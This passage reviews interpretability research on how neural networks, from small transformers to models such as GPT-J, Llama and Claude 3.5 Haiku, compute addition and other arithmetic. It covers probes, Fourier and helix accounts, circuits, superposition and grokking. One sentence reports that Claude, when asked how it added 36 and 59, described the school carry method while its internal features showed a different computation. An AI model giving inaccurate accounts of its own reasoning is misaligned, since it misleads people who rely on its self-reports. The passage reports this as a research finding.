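An easier way to look for an intermediate value is to fit a simple formula, called a linear probe, that predicts the value from a network's activations. A good fit shows that the activations contain information about the value, but not that the network uses it. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) found a clear case where a probe fit well but the network didn't use the information.

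Transformers were trained to pick out one digit of a number written in another base. Each input gives a number N from 0 to 999, a base B from 2 to 30, and a digit position D, counted from the right and starting at 0. For example, 500 in base 7 is 1313, so the digit at position 2 is 3. There are roughly 120,000 possible inputs.

The textbook method divides N by B to the power D, rounds down, and takes the remainder after dividing by B. To find the digit at position 2 of 500 in base 7, it divides 500 by 49 to get about 10.2, rounds down to 10, and takes the remainder after dividing by 7, which is 3. The power and the quotient are exactly defined values that the network might compute as intermediate steps.

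Three networks with different seeds averaged 99.83 percent accuracy on combinations of numbers and bases not in their training data. Darade and Thorat applied linear probes to the activations at each input symbol. At the symbol for D, the probes predicted the power almost perfectly and explained 96 percent of the variance in the quotient, compared with 50 percent for a linear formula that used only N, B and D. The networks therefore seemed to follow the textbook method.

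Probes could read much of the same information from untrained networks with random weights, in some cases almost as well as from trained ones. This was a warning sign, because even a random network mixes its inputs in many ways, and a probe can combine those mixtures into a quantity the network never needed.

To find out what the networks used, Darade and Thorat blocked the output positions from reading the symbol for D, in some or all of the ten layers:

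| Layers blocked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.8% |
| First two | 73.1% |
| Last six | 99.8% |
| Last eight | 91.0% |
| Last nine | 35.1% |
| All ten | 32.1% |

The outputs depended most on information from the early layers. That information could still include the quotient, which could already be decoded fairly well from those layers with probes. So Darade and Thorat replaced the information passed from this symbol to the outputs with information from another question.

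Suppose the network is asked for the digit at position 2 of 500 in base 7, and the replacement comes from the same question about 300. If the outputs read the quotient, they would receive about 6.1 instead of 10.2, and the answer would change from 3 to 6. In the experiment, replacements from questions with a different number N or a different base B never changed the answer. When only the position D differed, the network gave the other question's answer 99.84 percent of the time. The outputs therefore read the position from this symbol, and the quotient that the probes found there did not affect the answer by this route.

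A search for a smaller circuit gave a similar result. N, B and D reached the output positions by mostly separate routes, and the networks still got 93.4 percent of the answers right when they could use only these routes. The circuits for the three seeds were nearly identical. Darade and Thorat describe these circuits as sufficient but don't claim they are the only ones. They did not work out how the output positions combine the three numbers, so the networks may still compute a quotient there.

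## Full grids of sums inside large language models

The search for a carried one in Gemma and Llama started from a guess about how the models add. Researchers can also work without a guess, by giving a model trained on ordinary text every sum in a range and recording how each neuron or feature activates on each one. With two operands from 0 to 99, this takes 10,000 prompts, fewer than the number of cells in the table for addition modulo 113.

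Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) ran three models on this grid in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0 percent of the sums right, GPT-J 80.5 percent and Pythia-6.9B 77.2 percent. All three read each of these numbers as a single symbol, much as the small networks do. The percentages have no sampling error, but they hold only for the paper's prompts. The models did significantly worse when given just the sum, without instructions.

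The grid is therefore exhaustive only for the operands in one prompt format. A language model accepts any text, and writing the same operands in another format gives another table of results. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) drew on a pool of 2,520 multiplications for Llama 3 8B. The model got 75.4 percent right when the problems were written in symbols, 96.9 percent when they were written as Python code and 65.3 percent when they were written as word problems.

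### Reading an operand plot

An operand plot shows one feature's activity on the whole grid, with a cell for each pair of operands. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, drew plots of this kind for single neurons, measured at the equals sign, and many had patterns that a person could recognise. The shape of the pattern shows what the feature responds to:

| Pattern | What the feature responds to |
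|---|---|
| One horizontal or vertical band | One operand in a range, such as 50 to 59 |
| Evenly spaced horizontal or vertical lines | The last digit of one operand |
| One diagonal stripe | The sum (a thin stripe for an exact value, a wide one for a rough value) |
| Evenly spaced diagonal stripes | The last digit of the sum |
| Evenly spaced dots | The last digits of both operands |
| One patch | Both operands near particular values |

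The stripes are diagonal because adding one to a and subtracting one from b leaves the sum unchanged, so all pairs with the same sum lie on a diagonal. A feature for "a ends in 6 and b ends in 9" appears as 100 dots, spaced ten apart in both directions.

### Two paths through 36 + 59

Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models, adds 36 and 59 to get 95. They used a tool related to the sparse autoencoder to approximate the model's MLP layers with features that are easier to interpret. The approximation has a sizeable error, so they tested their findings by changing features in the model itself.

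The model uses two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit, with a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leading to a feature for sums that end in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

The feature for "6 plus 9" works like an entry in a memorized addition table. The network needs this intermediate step because of how neurons add up their inputs. Suppose a neuron adds one number that depends on the first operand to another that depends on the second, and is on when the total is positive. If it is on for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be on for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because its totals for the first two sums add up to the same amount as its totals for the other two. So a neuron that reads the operands directly can't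 be on for every pair that adds up to 5 and off for all other pairs.

When the researchers reversed the activity of the features for the 6 in 36, the last-digit path broke down but the rough path stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. Reversing the features for the 9 in 59 gave 91, although 6 + 6 ends in 2. The experiments therefore support two separable paths, but they don't show that the model follows the last-digit table exactly.

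When asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The same features as before were active while it produced the answer. The two paths don't require a carry, which may be one reason swapping a carry often failed in the *MIB* tests, although those tests used other models.

### The same feature outside sums

The "6 plus 9" feature also fired in texts with no written sum. In a table of astronomical observations, for example, it fired where one period began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to be 45. It also fired just before the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume dates from 1960, so volume 36 dates from 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998 instead.

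The grid could not have shown this, because every cell contains a sum in the same format. The operand plot would look the same if the feature never fired anywhere else. The researchers found the other uses by searching ordinary text for passages where the feature was active. Such a search can prove that a feature has other uses, but it can't list them all.

### Waves in the answer

A feature for sums that end in 5 repeats every ten numbers, so it can also be described as a wave. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, looked for such waves in GPT-2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion weights. They trained it further on sums with operands from 0 to 260. They then tested it on a tenth of the roughly 68,000 pairs, and it got 99.74 percent of them right. Their figures therefore come from a sample of the grid.

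A Fourier transform splits the logits for the numbers from 0 to 520 into waves. For 15 + 93, a wave with period 2 raises the logits of all even numbers, and a wave with period 10 can raise those of 98, 108 and 118. Waves with long periods raise the logits of all numbers near 108. The five strongest waves are enough to identify the right answer.

To test whether the model needs these waves, Zhou and colleagues removed the slow ones or the fast ones (those with a period of about 10 or less) from the outputs of its layers. The table shows the accuracy that remained:

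| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Without slow waves in the MLPs, the model still got the last digit right but was often off by 10, 50 or 100. Without fast waves in attention, it was off by less than 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer, while attention mainly determines the last digit. The division isn't strict, because removing the fast waves from both lowers accuracy far more than the two separate removals combined. The MLPs must also carry information about the last digit, but the model mostly doesn't need it as long as attention supplies it.

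Zhou and colleagues also examined errors from models they had not trained further. In GPT-J, 93 percent of the errors were multiples of 10, and in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all of them were. This is consistent with a model that gets the last digit right by computing it separately, but it is weak evidence for waves, since forgetting to carry a 1 also produces an error of exactly 10.

### Numbers on a helix

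Kantamneni and Tegmark first examined how the models represent single numbers. They describe each number's activations with a straight line and four circles, on which positions repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line combined with a circle makes a helix. In this description, 36 and 46 share a position on the first three circles and differ only along the line and on the fourth circle.

They tested the description on GPT-J by replacing activations. For example, they could give the model 12 + 59, replace its activations for 12 with the helix's values for 36, and measure how much the logit of 95, which is 36 + 59, rose. In the best layer, real activations for the right number raised the logit by 8.34 on average, and the helix raised it by 7.21, or 86 percent as much. The nine directions of greatest variation, which use as many dimensions as the helix, raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial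 raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect.

The averages come from 100 pairs of prompts that the model could answer, so they describe only successful additions, not the whole grid. The helix also did less well on some other tasks, such as multiplication by 1.5, where it reached 5.16, compared with 7.86 for the real activations and 6.65 for the directions of greatest variation.

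According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J adds with the Clock, the method that Nanda and colleagues had found in their small transformer. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b, and later MLPs convert that helix into the answer. When Kantamneni and Tegmark kept about 4,600 neurons, 1 percent of the total, and set the others to their averages, the model could still complete 80 percent of the prompts. When they also replaced the inputs to these neurons with formulas made of lines and waves, the model kept roughly 75 percent of that performance.

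Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find out how the MLPs combine the two helices. This leaves a gap in the evidence for the Clock, because the Pizza method also ends with waves in a + b and differs only in how it computes them. They accept that the Clock may be only one of several methods the models use together.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues described the same kind of computation without waves. They studied two sizes of Llama 3, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on all four arithmetic operations. They used 100 prompts per operation to search for the attention heads and MLPs that matter, then tested the resulting circuit on 100 others.

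For Llama 3 8B, the circuit scored 0.96 on a scale where the full model scores 1 and a model with every component set to its average scores 0. Nikankin and colleagues take this to mean that the circuit accounts for 96 percent of the model's performance. But the scale compares the logit of the right answer with the highest logit, so the circuit still scores almost 1 when the right answer narrowly comes second. It can therefore score high even if it gives a fair number of wrong answers.

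In the middle and late layers, 200 neurons per layer were enough to keep this score high. Each neuron follows a rough rule, or heuristic. One is active for subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it slightly raises the logit of 158, as do other neurons with different rules. The model gives the right answer because more of these neurons raise the logit of 158 than of any other number. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" because the rules are separate and have no fixed order.

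The researchers labeled neurons automatically by comparing the prompts that activate each neuron most with the prompts that a rule would select. A neuron got a rule's label if the two lists overlapped by more than 60 percent, and 91 percent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation got at least one label. These labels are less exact than the formulas for small networks, because a neuron can depart from its rule on more than a third of the prompts and still get the label.

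### Where the accounts agree and conflict

| | Zhou and colleagues | Kantamneni and Tegmark | Nikankin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main model** | GPT-2-XL, further trained on sums | GPT-J | Llama 3 8B |
| **Range** | Operands up to 260 | Operands up to 99 | Operands and answers up to 1,000 |
| **Intervention** | Remove slow or fast waves | Insert a fitted helix or fitted neurons | Keep selected components, average the rest |
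| **Main result** | Accuracy falls from 99.7% to 5.9% or 27.1% | Fitted neurons keep about 75% of performance | Circuit scores 0.96; 91% of top neurons get a label |

The last row can't rank the three explanations, because each figure measures something different.

All three describe models that combine partial information about the answer, some of it about size and some about remainders. Part of the disagreement is over how to describe the same behavior. If a neuron is active when the sum ends in 5, Nikankin and colleagues would say it follows a remainder rule, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would say it follows a wave with period 10.

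The papers' claims about the algorithm are harder to reconcile. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use no coherent algorithm, while Kantamneni and Tegmark name one, though both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia. The operand plots partly support both views. Many show the regular stripes that waves would produce. But some features in Claude respond to numbers that start with particular digits, such as 950 to 959, and waves with the four periods describe these features poorly.

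The findings on the role of attention also conflict. In GPT-2-XL, attention helps determine the last digit, whereas in the other two studies it mostly moves the operands to the last position, where the MLPs add them. The difference may come from GPT-2-XL's extra training on sums or from the models themselves.

*Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, cites research that found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in models that read a three-digit number as one symbol. It also cites work on mistakes, which the studies of correctly answered prompts leave out. That work found that how closely a model's output representation follows a sine wave predicts its accuracy at arithmetic. It also found that in sums of large numbers, noise can push an internal carry signal over a boundary between digits and leave the answer off by one.

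### Symbols, words, code and pictures

Although accuracy depends so much on the format, Llama 3 models use some of the same neurons for symbols, word problems and code. Naganna and colleagues searched three of these models for the most important neurons in each format. The three lists overlapped most when limited to the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Removing the shared neurons from Llama 3 8B quickly destroyed its ability to do arithmetic, while removing as many random neurons had little effect.

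They then took problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97 percent of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85 percent in multiplication. Naganna and colleagues infer that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit rather than from separate circuits. The high correction rates are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because these neurons are in the later layers, where the answer is already forming. Copying their activity could supply a finished answer regardless of why the run had failed.

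The neurons' roles vary more across formats than their locations do. Averaged over the four operations, only 30.6 percent of the shared neurons got exactly the same labels in all three formats, although most labels overlapped. For addition, the figure was 53.9 percent. A neuron's operand plot in one format therefore only partly predicts its plot in another.

In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model represents 52 the same way when it comes from 17 + 35 as from 91 − 39. They tested Gemma 4 12B on sums and differences from 0 to 99, written as text or shown as pictures, with 5,050 problems per operation. For each combination of operation and format, they found 22 directions in a late layer along which swapping values between two problems usually swapped the answers.

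Directions found for one operation kept 77 percent of their usual effect when applied to the other operation in the same format, whether text or pictures. Directions transferred between text and pictures for the same operation kept 53 percent, which rose to 91 percent when the directions were rotated and rescaled. The numbers are thus arranged in much the same way in all four combinations of operation and format, but the arrangements are rotated relative to one another.

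Gemma writes its answers one digit at a time, and 13 of the 22 directions have almost no effect on the upcoming digit but do affect the one after it. When Juan and colleagues replaced the values for 52 in these directions with those for 57, the model still wrote the 5, and in 77.6 percent of such swaps its top choice for the second digit changed to match. So the model holds the whole answer before it starts to write. The same arrangement appeared when the model only had to repeat a number, so it doesn't show that the model computes addition and subtraction in the same way.

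### Compared with small networks

Waves appear both in networks trained on one small table and in models trained on text, but their periods have different origins. In the small networks, the frequencies change with the seed. All frequencies are equivalent in a table modulo 113, since multiplying every symbol by the same number can turn any frequency into any other and leaves the rule for addition intact. In language models, periods of 2, 5 and 10 recur, as one would expect from training on text with numbers in base ten.

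Unlike modular addition, ordinary addition requires a language model to keep track of the size of numbers, because a wave with period 10 has the same value at 85 and 95. The model can encode size with long-period waves, a linear representation or features for ranges of numbers.

Waves don't always develop when a network learns ordinary addition from scratch. Zhou and colleagues found none in GPT-2-XL when they trained it on sums starting from random weights. It reached 94.4 percent accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. The smaller GPT-2 Small reached only 54 percent, but got every test sum right when it started with the number embeddings of a model trained on text. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that in networks trained only on addition, how numbers are split into symbols determines whether waves appear. When each number is one symbol, several strategies work, and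 the outcome varies with the training method.

No formula for a language model is as complete as the five-term formula for the small transformer's logits. In GPT-J, formulas for thousands of neurons preserved about three quarters of the performance on a task where the model itself gets a fifth of the answers wrong. How much waves explain also varies between models. Juan and colleagues found that the most wave-like directions recovered 84 percent of the effect of swapping answers in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 23 percent in Gemma 4 12B.

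The closest comparison comes from questions that are themselves modular, such as which month is six months after August. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B on every month with every shift from 1 to 24, a table of 288 questions, and on similar tables for weekdays and hours. To answer the August question, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. Although it represents the months in a circle, it does not add by turning around that circle, as the small networks do.

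Feucht and colleagues showed this by moving activity between prompts. Activity from "6+8=" made the model answer February to other questions about months, and activity from a question about months made it complete a sum with 14. At this stage, the model represented 9 and 21 differently, although both stand for September. When the model got a month question wrong, the moved activity still gave the right sum in 63 percent of cases, so many of the errors arose when the model converted the sum to a month.

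The addition step relies on the same 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of one layer, for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. These neurons fall into groups by period, much as those in Nanda and colleagues' network fell into groups by frequency. The periods fit base ten rather than the 12 months or 7 days. The model could not do sums modulo 7, 12 or 24 when Feucht and colleagues asked for them directly, although even a one-layer transformer can learn to add modulo 113.

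## What a full table cannot show about realistic inputs

A full table gives exact results for one network on one set of inputs. Applying those results to a network in everyday use requires further assumptions, any of which could be wrong.

### Counting every pair once

Accuracy on a full table gives every input pair the same weight, but users ask some questions far more often than others. Suppose a network that adds modulo 113 fails on 128 of the 12,769 pairs. Its error rate on the table is 1 percent, but its error rate in use would be 20 percent if those 128 pairs made up a fifth of all queries.

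The networks that find the largest of four numbers copy the smallest numbers unreliably. Someone who mostly compared small numbers would therefore see a much higher error rate than the one measured over all lists.

Descriptions of neurons also depend on how the inputs are weighted. The "joint" neuron has activity cos(2π(a + b)/5), and with equal weights, neither operand alone explains any of its variance. But if b is 0 in nine queries out of ten and the other four values share the rest equally, a alone explains 77 percent of it.

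This limit is the easiest to deal with, because the researcher has a result for every cell. Anyone who knows how often each pair comes up can recalculate the error rate without running the network again. If the network gets every cell right, the error rate is zero whatever the frequencies. Even without exact frequencies, a researcher who knows that no pair comes up more than five times as often as the average pair can conclude that the 128 failures affect at most about 5 percent of queries.

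### Nothing outside the table

Networks in use often receive out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike their training data. A network that accepts only 113 number symbols receives no such inputs. It hasn't trained on the test cells, but researchers usually draw them at random from the same grid as the training cells. Holding out a block instead, such as the 1,024 pairs in which both operands exceed 80, would be a harder test, although the network would still have trained on every symbol in other pairs.

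Having no inputs outside the table also makes explanations look more reliable than they are. Researchers often simplify a network before interpreting it, for example by keeping only the directions along which its activations vary most. On a full table, they can compute those directions from every input the network will ever receive. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested simplified models on inputs that were not used to simplify them.

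Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, the second attention layer attends to the most recent bracket still open. The researchers used a sample of 1,000 training strings to simplify the vectors that determine where this layer attends. With as few as four dimensions, the simplified model made almost the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified model's predictions often differed from it.

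Another simplification, which forced the layer to attend to a single bracket, instead made the model slightly better than the original on strings with deeper nesting than in training. The original got about 75 percent of these strings right, so a researcher who relied on the simplified version would have overestimated the original's accuracy.

The gap also appeared in four-layer models trained to complete Java code. When the researchers simplified one attention head at a time, the predictions stayed closer to the original model's on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The largest effect was on words that had already appeared in the same function. Simplifying one head reduced agreement on these words to 75 percent in Java and to as little as 61 percent in the other languages. More deeply nested Java code showed no clear gap.

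Friedman and colleagues suggest that some features vary little in the training data but matter on new inputs, so a method that keeps only the largest variation discards them. The formula for Nanda and colleagues' network can safely leave out 5 percent of the variance in the logits only because the table contains every possible pair, so there are no new inputs on which the missing part could matter.

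Later studies suggest that explanations can sometimes predict behaviour on new kinds of input. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of transformers on simple synthetic tasks where several rules fit the training distribution perfectly and differ only outside it. They successfully used each network's attention patterns on ordinary inputs to predict which rule it would follow on the new ones. However, ablations showed that a pattern could suppress the rule it predicted, so a pattern that reliably predicts a behaviour does not necessarily cause it.

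Features that play a causal role in a model's behaviour may still be the more robust predictors of it. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used internal features to predict whether language models would answer correctly. Causal features gave better predictions on out-of-distribution inputs than features chosen without regard to cause.

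A circuit can change when researchers search for it with slightly different examples. *Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses this narrower problem by certifying that the circuit stays the same under a limited number of edits to the dataset. The guarantee holds only for that dataset and that kind of edit, and a stable circuit may still capture only part of the computation.

### A network with room to spare

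Language models probably store many of their features in superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard model, in which a layer's activations are a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature. A layer with 128 dimensions has room for at most 128 directions at right angles to one another. If it stores more features than that, some directions overlap, and a reading of one feature also picks up part of the others, which is called interference.

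Interference does little harm if features are rarely active. Suppose one dimension stores two features, one as positive values and the other as negative. Each feature is 1 on a random 1 percent of inputs and 0 on the rest. Reading the positive part as one feature and the negative part as the other gives an error only when both are active, on about 1 input in 10,000. This method leaves about 1 percent of each feature's variance unexplained, whereas a linear formula leaves half unexplained, however rare the features are.

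A network that only adds modulo 113 has little need for superposition. The embedding of Nanda and colleagues' transformer has six strong frequencies, whose sines and cosines take up 12 of its 128 dimensions. Waves that shared dimensions would also interfere almost all the time, because each is nonzero on almost every pair of inputs. A language model, by contrast, needs features for a huge range of subjects, most of which are absent from any given text.

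A method that works on the small network can therefore fail on the large one. Suppose features A and B have unit-length directions with a cosine similarity of 0.3. If A is 0 and B is 5, projecting the activations onto A's direction gives 1.5, so A seems active. Removing A's direction from the activations also removes 9 percent of B's squared magnitude, so an ablation meant only for A damages B too. A researcher who tests only inputs on which B is off would miss both problems.

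Overlap can affect computation as well as storage. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) designed a layer that computes the AND of every pair among m features, with a small error. If few features are active at once, the layer needs only about m^(2/3) neurons, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. For 1,000 features, that would be on the order of 100 neurons for 499,500 pairs. Each neuron must then contribute to thousands of ANDs, so researchers couldn't sort the neurons into separate groups the way Nanda and colleagues sorted theirs by frequency. The construction proves that such weights exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them.

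Researchers also find it hard to tell whether they have recovered overlapping features. Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common tests. A neuron can also respond to several features without superposition, if the features are at right angles to one another but their directions don't line up with single neurons.

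Small tasks can help here because researchers can make a layer too narrow for its features to have separate dimensions and still know what those features are. The overlap between features can still be hard to explain even when every input is available, as Gross and colleagues found with the copying step in their networks.

### Thousands of passes over the same pairs

Nanda and colleagues trained their network with weight decay for tens of thousands of passes over the same few thousand pairs. Language models usually make close to a single pass over a very large collection of text, so they have much less opportunity to memorize a training set first and replace the memorized answers later. Even on modular addition, the delay before the network generalizes can disappear when the table is larger.

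Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that grokking is mostly confined to small algorithmic datasets. They write that attempts to observe the standard effect in realistic settings had failed, and that researchers had produced it on other kinds of data by starting with much larger weights than usual. They conclude that explaining grokking for its own sake has little value, but they see grokking as a useful test for broader theories of learning. For example, work on grokking drew attention to numerical problems in softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, and led to a more stable alternative.

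Two groups have since reported similar delays in language-model training. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) examined ten saved copies of OLMoE, a model with 7 billion weights that sends each input through a selection of smaller networks called experts. They counted a text as memorized once the model's loss on it was low and stable. When they matched groups of memorized texts with similar benchmark questions, they found that accuracy on the questions rose well after the loss on the texts had levelled off. The delay was longer for texts the model memorized later, and there was no single jump in accuracy across all tasks.

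Different inputs came to follow more similar routes through the model's experts, even after the loss had stopped falling. Li and colleagues interpret this as the model moving from memorized answers to shared knowledge.

Their definition of memorization makes the comparison with small tables uncertain. They acknowledge that the loss on a text can level off before the model has trained on that text. In that case the model has already generalised to it, whereas a network trained on a small table memorizes pairs it has seen many times. They also focused on texts the model memorized early, which makes a later rise in accuracy easier to find.

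In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) raise two more objections to the OLMoE study. The study fine-tuned each copy before testing it, so the improvement may not come from pretraining alone. It also defined grokking through the training loss, without a separate validation set.

Muckatira and colleagues trained models with 35 to 130 million weights on web text and measured whether they preferred correct sentences to slightly altered, incorrect ones, such as a sentence with "this sketches" in place of "this sketch". They counted a pair as exposed if either of the contrasting phrases appeared word for word in the training text. In the models with 60 million weights, accuracy on exposed pairs reached 80 percent sooner than accuracy on the other pairs, by 100 to 900 steps in a 2,000-step run.

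This result covers five grammar datasets out of 67. The researchers dropped 61 because the model learned them too early or not well enough, or because they didn't suit the method, and then dropped one more that showed no delay. Random splits of the same sizes did not reproduce the delays in the remaining five, so group size can't explain them. But phrases that appear in web text probably also contain more common words, and the random splits don't rule this out as the cause. An unexposed phrase can also follow a grammatical rule that the model has seen many times in other sentences.

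Both studies make it plausible that a language model can learn particular examples before it generalizes to similar ones. They are weaker evidence for the three phases that Nanda and colleagues described, because neither group identified an algorithm that gradually replaced memorized answers.

### Too many inputs to list

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If it has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible inputs grows like this:

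| Length in tokens | Possible inputs | Time to run them at a million per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 0.05 seconds |
| 2 | 2.5 billion | 42 minutes |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ | 4 years |
| 4 | 6.25 × 10¹⁸ | 198,000 years |

Most of these inputs are nonsense, but even the meaningful ones are too numerous to list. Davis (2024), in *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models*, puts the number of grammatical and meaningful 15-word English sentences at more than 10⁵⁰, while addition modulo 23 has 529 cases. Faster computers wouldn't make the full list feasible, and nobody has a precise rule for which sentences belong on it.

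An explanation can still cover inputs that no one has run. Gross and colleagues' cubic proof did this for lists of twenty numbers by using a small set of cases to represent all the others. Nobody has found a comparable method for ordinary text.

### Which tasks researchers choose

Casper, who set the hidden-label challenges, criticizes several well-known papers for not explaining why they chose their tasks. Readers therefore can't tell whether the researchers picked a task because it suited their methods. He compares the risk to p-hacking, in which a scientist tries many analyses and reports only the ones that work. He doesn't show that anyone chose tasks this way, but he asks researchers to say how they selected theirs.

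Casper also argues that tasks with simple solutions remove the hardest part of the work, coming up with a hypothesis about what the network does. Someone who studies modular addition can draw on centuries of mathematics. Engineers train networks for problems that no one knows how to solve with a short program, so a researcher studying those networks would have no comparable knowledge to draw on. Casper does not dispute the results, and he considers the analysis of modular addition thorough enough to leave little doubt.

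Results from less tidy tables give his argument some support. Power and colleagues' networks did not generalise on a short cubic rule, and Chen and colleagues could only partly explain how theirs multiply modulo 165. If researchers had started with these tables, small networks might have seemed much harder to understand. On the other hand, researchers can know the rule without knowing how a network computes it, as they learned when Nanda and colleagues found that their network used sines and cosines.

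Davis criticises the conclusions researchers draw from synthetic tasks. He reviewed a 2024 study in which Ye, Xu, Li and Allen-Zhu trained a transformer from scratch on artificial word problems and made claims about how language models reason. The sentences all followed one template, and many made no sense. All the arithmetic was modulo 23, so if 7 children have 20 cookies each, they have 2 cookies in total. Modular arithmetic also breaks the usual connection between the size of numbers and addition and multiplication.

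In Davis's view, a transformer trained only on these problems isn't a language model, so we can learn almost nothing from the results about how language models handle real word problems. He accepts one finding, that the network learned to give the shortest solution and almost always avoided unnecessary steps.

Davis expects the reply that the study was meant to examine transformers in a controlled, idealised setting, much as physicists study idealised systems. He answers that the researchers should then have used plain equations modulo 23 and described the work that way, and that he would not have written his critique if they had. His objection therefore applies to claims about language models, not to studies that present their task as modular arithmetic.

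Some defenders of interpretability research also want researchers to choose different tasks. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that deep causal theories eventually pay off in science and engineering, but urges researchers to analyse problems that matter instead of only toy ones.

### The case for small models

Nanda sees small models as a place to form ideas that researchers must then test on real language models. He thinks many people skip the test and build elegant theories from toy models without finding out whether real models work that way. The studies of addition in GPT-J and Llama are such tests, and they found waves in large models but not always the same method of adding.

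Another argument for small models is that studying a large model on a narrow set of inputs, such as sums in one format, can be more misleading. Other features and circuits that share the same neurons may be inactive on those inputs, so the explanation can fail when the inputs change. For example, the "6 plus 9" feature in Claude also fired in texts with no written sum. An explanation of a small network on its full table has no such hidden exceptions. It may not apply to other networks, but the researcher knows that this remains an open question.

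Supporters also compare small networks to laboratory organisms. Mendel worked out rules of heredity from pea plants because he could cross them, count their offspring and follow a few clear traits. Medical researchers test treatments on mice for similar reasons, although many treatments that work in mice fail in people. On this view, a small network is worth studying for the principles it reveals, and researchers can later test which of them hold in larger models.

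The comparison is weaker in one respect, because mice and people have common ancestors, so biologists have reason to expect similar mechanisms. A network that adds modulo 113 may have the same basic design as a language model, but it learned from completely different data. Barez and colleagues list generalisability among the field's open problems. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) proposes ways to judge when a finding about one model should hold for another. It reports that developmental milestones were very consistent across seeds of the same model and highly correlated across models, with some differences in timing.

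Simple inputs have also limited research in biology. Friedman and colleagues point out that early research on the retina used plain bars and grids. When scientists switched to natural scenes, they made many new discoveries, including cells that respond only when an object moves differently from its background. No experiment with a simple bar or grid could have revealed what those cells do.
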